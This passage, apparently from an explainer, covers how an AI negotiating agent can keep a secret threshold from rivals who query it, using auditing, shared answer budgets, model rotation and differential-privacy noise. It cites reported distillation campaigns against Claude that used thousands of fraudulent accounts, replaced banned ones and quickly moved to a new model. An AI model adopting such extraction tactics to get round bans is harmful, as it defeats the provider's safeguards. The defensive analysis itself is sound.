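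In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy they called *simulatable auditing*. The auditor decides whether to refuse by looking only at the question and the earlier questions and answers, never at the secret. A rival could work out the decision for itself, so it learns nothing new from a refusal. In Nissim's example, the auditor would always refuse to name the largest number after revealing the sum, because three equal numbers are always possible. The drawback is that the auditor refuses many questions it could have answered harmlessly. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* extends protection against leaks through refusals to mixtures of questions about sums, largest and smallest values, and deviations.

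The simplest safe rule for an agent in a negotiation is to refuse a whole category of question every time, starting the first time a rival asks, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

### Rivals who share answers

Limiting how many questions each rival may ask doesn't protect a secret if rivals cooperate. If five rivals may each ask two questions, they can take turns and find the threshold in ten questions. One rival can also pose as many. Anthropic said a single network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing its distillation traffic with ordinary requests and replacing accounts as the company banned them, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

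Rivals can pool the answers they receive, so the owner should keep one count per secret that covers every answer given to anyone. But a hostile rival could then use up the whole allowance before honest partners ask anything. The owner can avoid this by giving everyone the same answers to the same fixed list of questions, because rivals who pool identical answers learn nothing new.

### Changing the model between rounds

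An owner can also make old answers useless by changing the secret. If the agent's threshold changes completely after every negotiation, the rival has to restart its search each time. But the owner then can't choose the threshold that suits it best. Small changes don't help much, because if each new threshold falls within 50 of 600, a rival that has learned this range can always threaten at level 650.

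Changing the model also makes the verifier's evidence out of date, so the two sides have to pay to repeat the tests. A determined rival can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

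### Adding random noise

Finally, the owner can make some answers wrong at random, but a little noise usually doesn't help much. In an example by Boreale and Pampaloni, an attacker tries to find one person's record in a table of ten hospital records by asking two questions about that person. With exact answers, the attacker's chance of picking the right record rises from 10% to 60%. If the source shifts each reported age by up to a year, the chance still rises to 53%.

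Noise can also cancel out over many answers. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack on Diffix, a system that adds noise to counts of records in a database. The attacker asks for the counts of many overlapping groups and computes the records that best fit all the noisy answers. In simulations of a similar system, each calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop.

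*Differential privacy* measures how much protection noise gives. An answer has a privacy loss of ε if changing the secret can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. Suppose the inspector tells the truth about the threshold 52.5% of the time and gives the opposite answer 47.5% of the time. The ratio of these is 1.105, or e<sup>0.1</sup>, so each answer has a privacy loss of 0.1. One such answer can multiply the rival's chance of guessing the threshold correctly by at most 1.105, whereas an exact answer can double it.

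Losses accumulate as the rival asks more questions. The simple rule adds them up, so 100 answers at 0.1 each have a total loss of 10. A more advanced rule, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, takes into account that random errors rarely all favour the rival. For k answers with a loss of ε each, the total is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1),

where δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, this is 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9.

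A loss of 10 allows the rival's chance of naming the threshold to grow by a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees nothing when there are only 1,024 levels. With the advanced rule the factor is about 350, so the rival's chance can't be more than about 34%. Both are worst-case limits. For example, a rival that asks the same question 100 times and believes the majority will get the answer right only about 69% of the time.

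But the noise confuses an honest verifier just as much, and if it is strong enough to hide whether the agent will pay, the verifier can't find out either. Suppose the supplier from earlier puts the probability that the agent will pay at 60% but needs 80% before it ships. One noisy "yes" raises its estimate to only 62.4%. It needs ten more yeses than noes to get past 80%, which takes about 200 answers on average even if the agent really will pay. By then the simple rule gives a total privacy loss of 20.

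Noise works better when the secret is a small part of what the verifier wants to know. Suppose the verifier wants to know how often the owner pays on time, and the owner wants to hide whether it paid one particular supplier late. Over 10,000 past orders, one late payment changes the number of on-time payments by 1. Random noise of about 10 orders either way hides that payment with a privacy loss of 0.1, and it changes the reported share of on-time payments by only about 0.1 percentage points.
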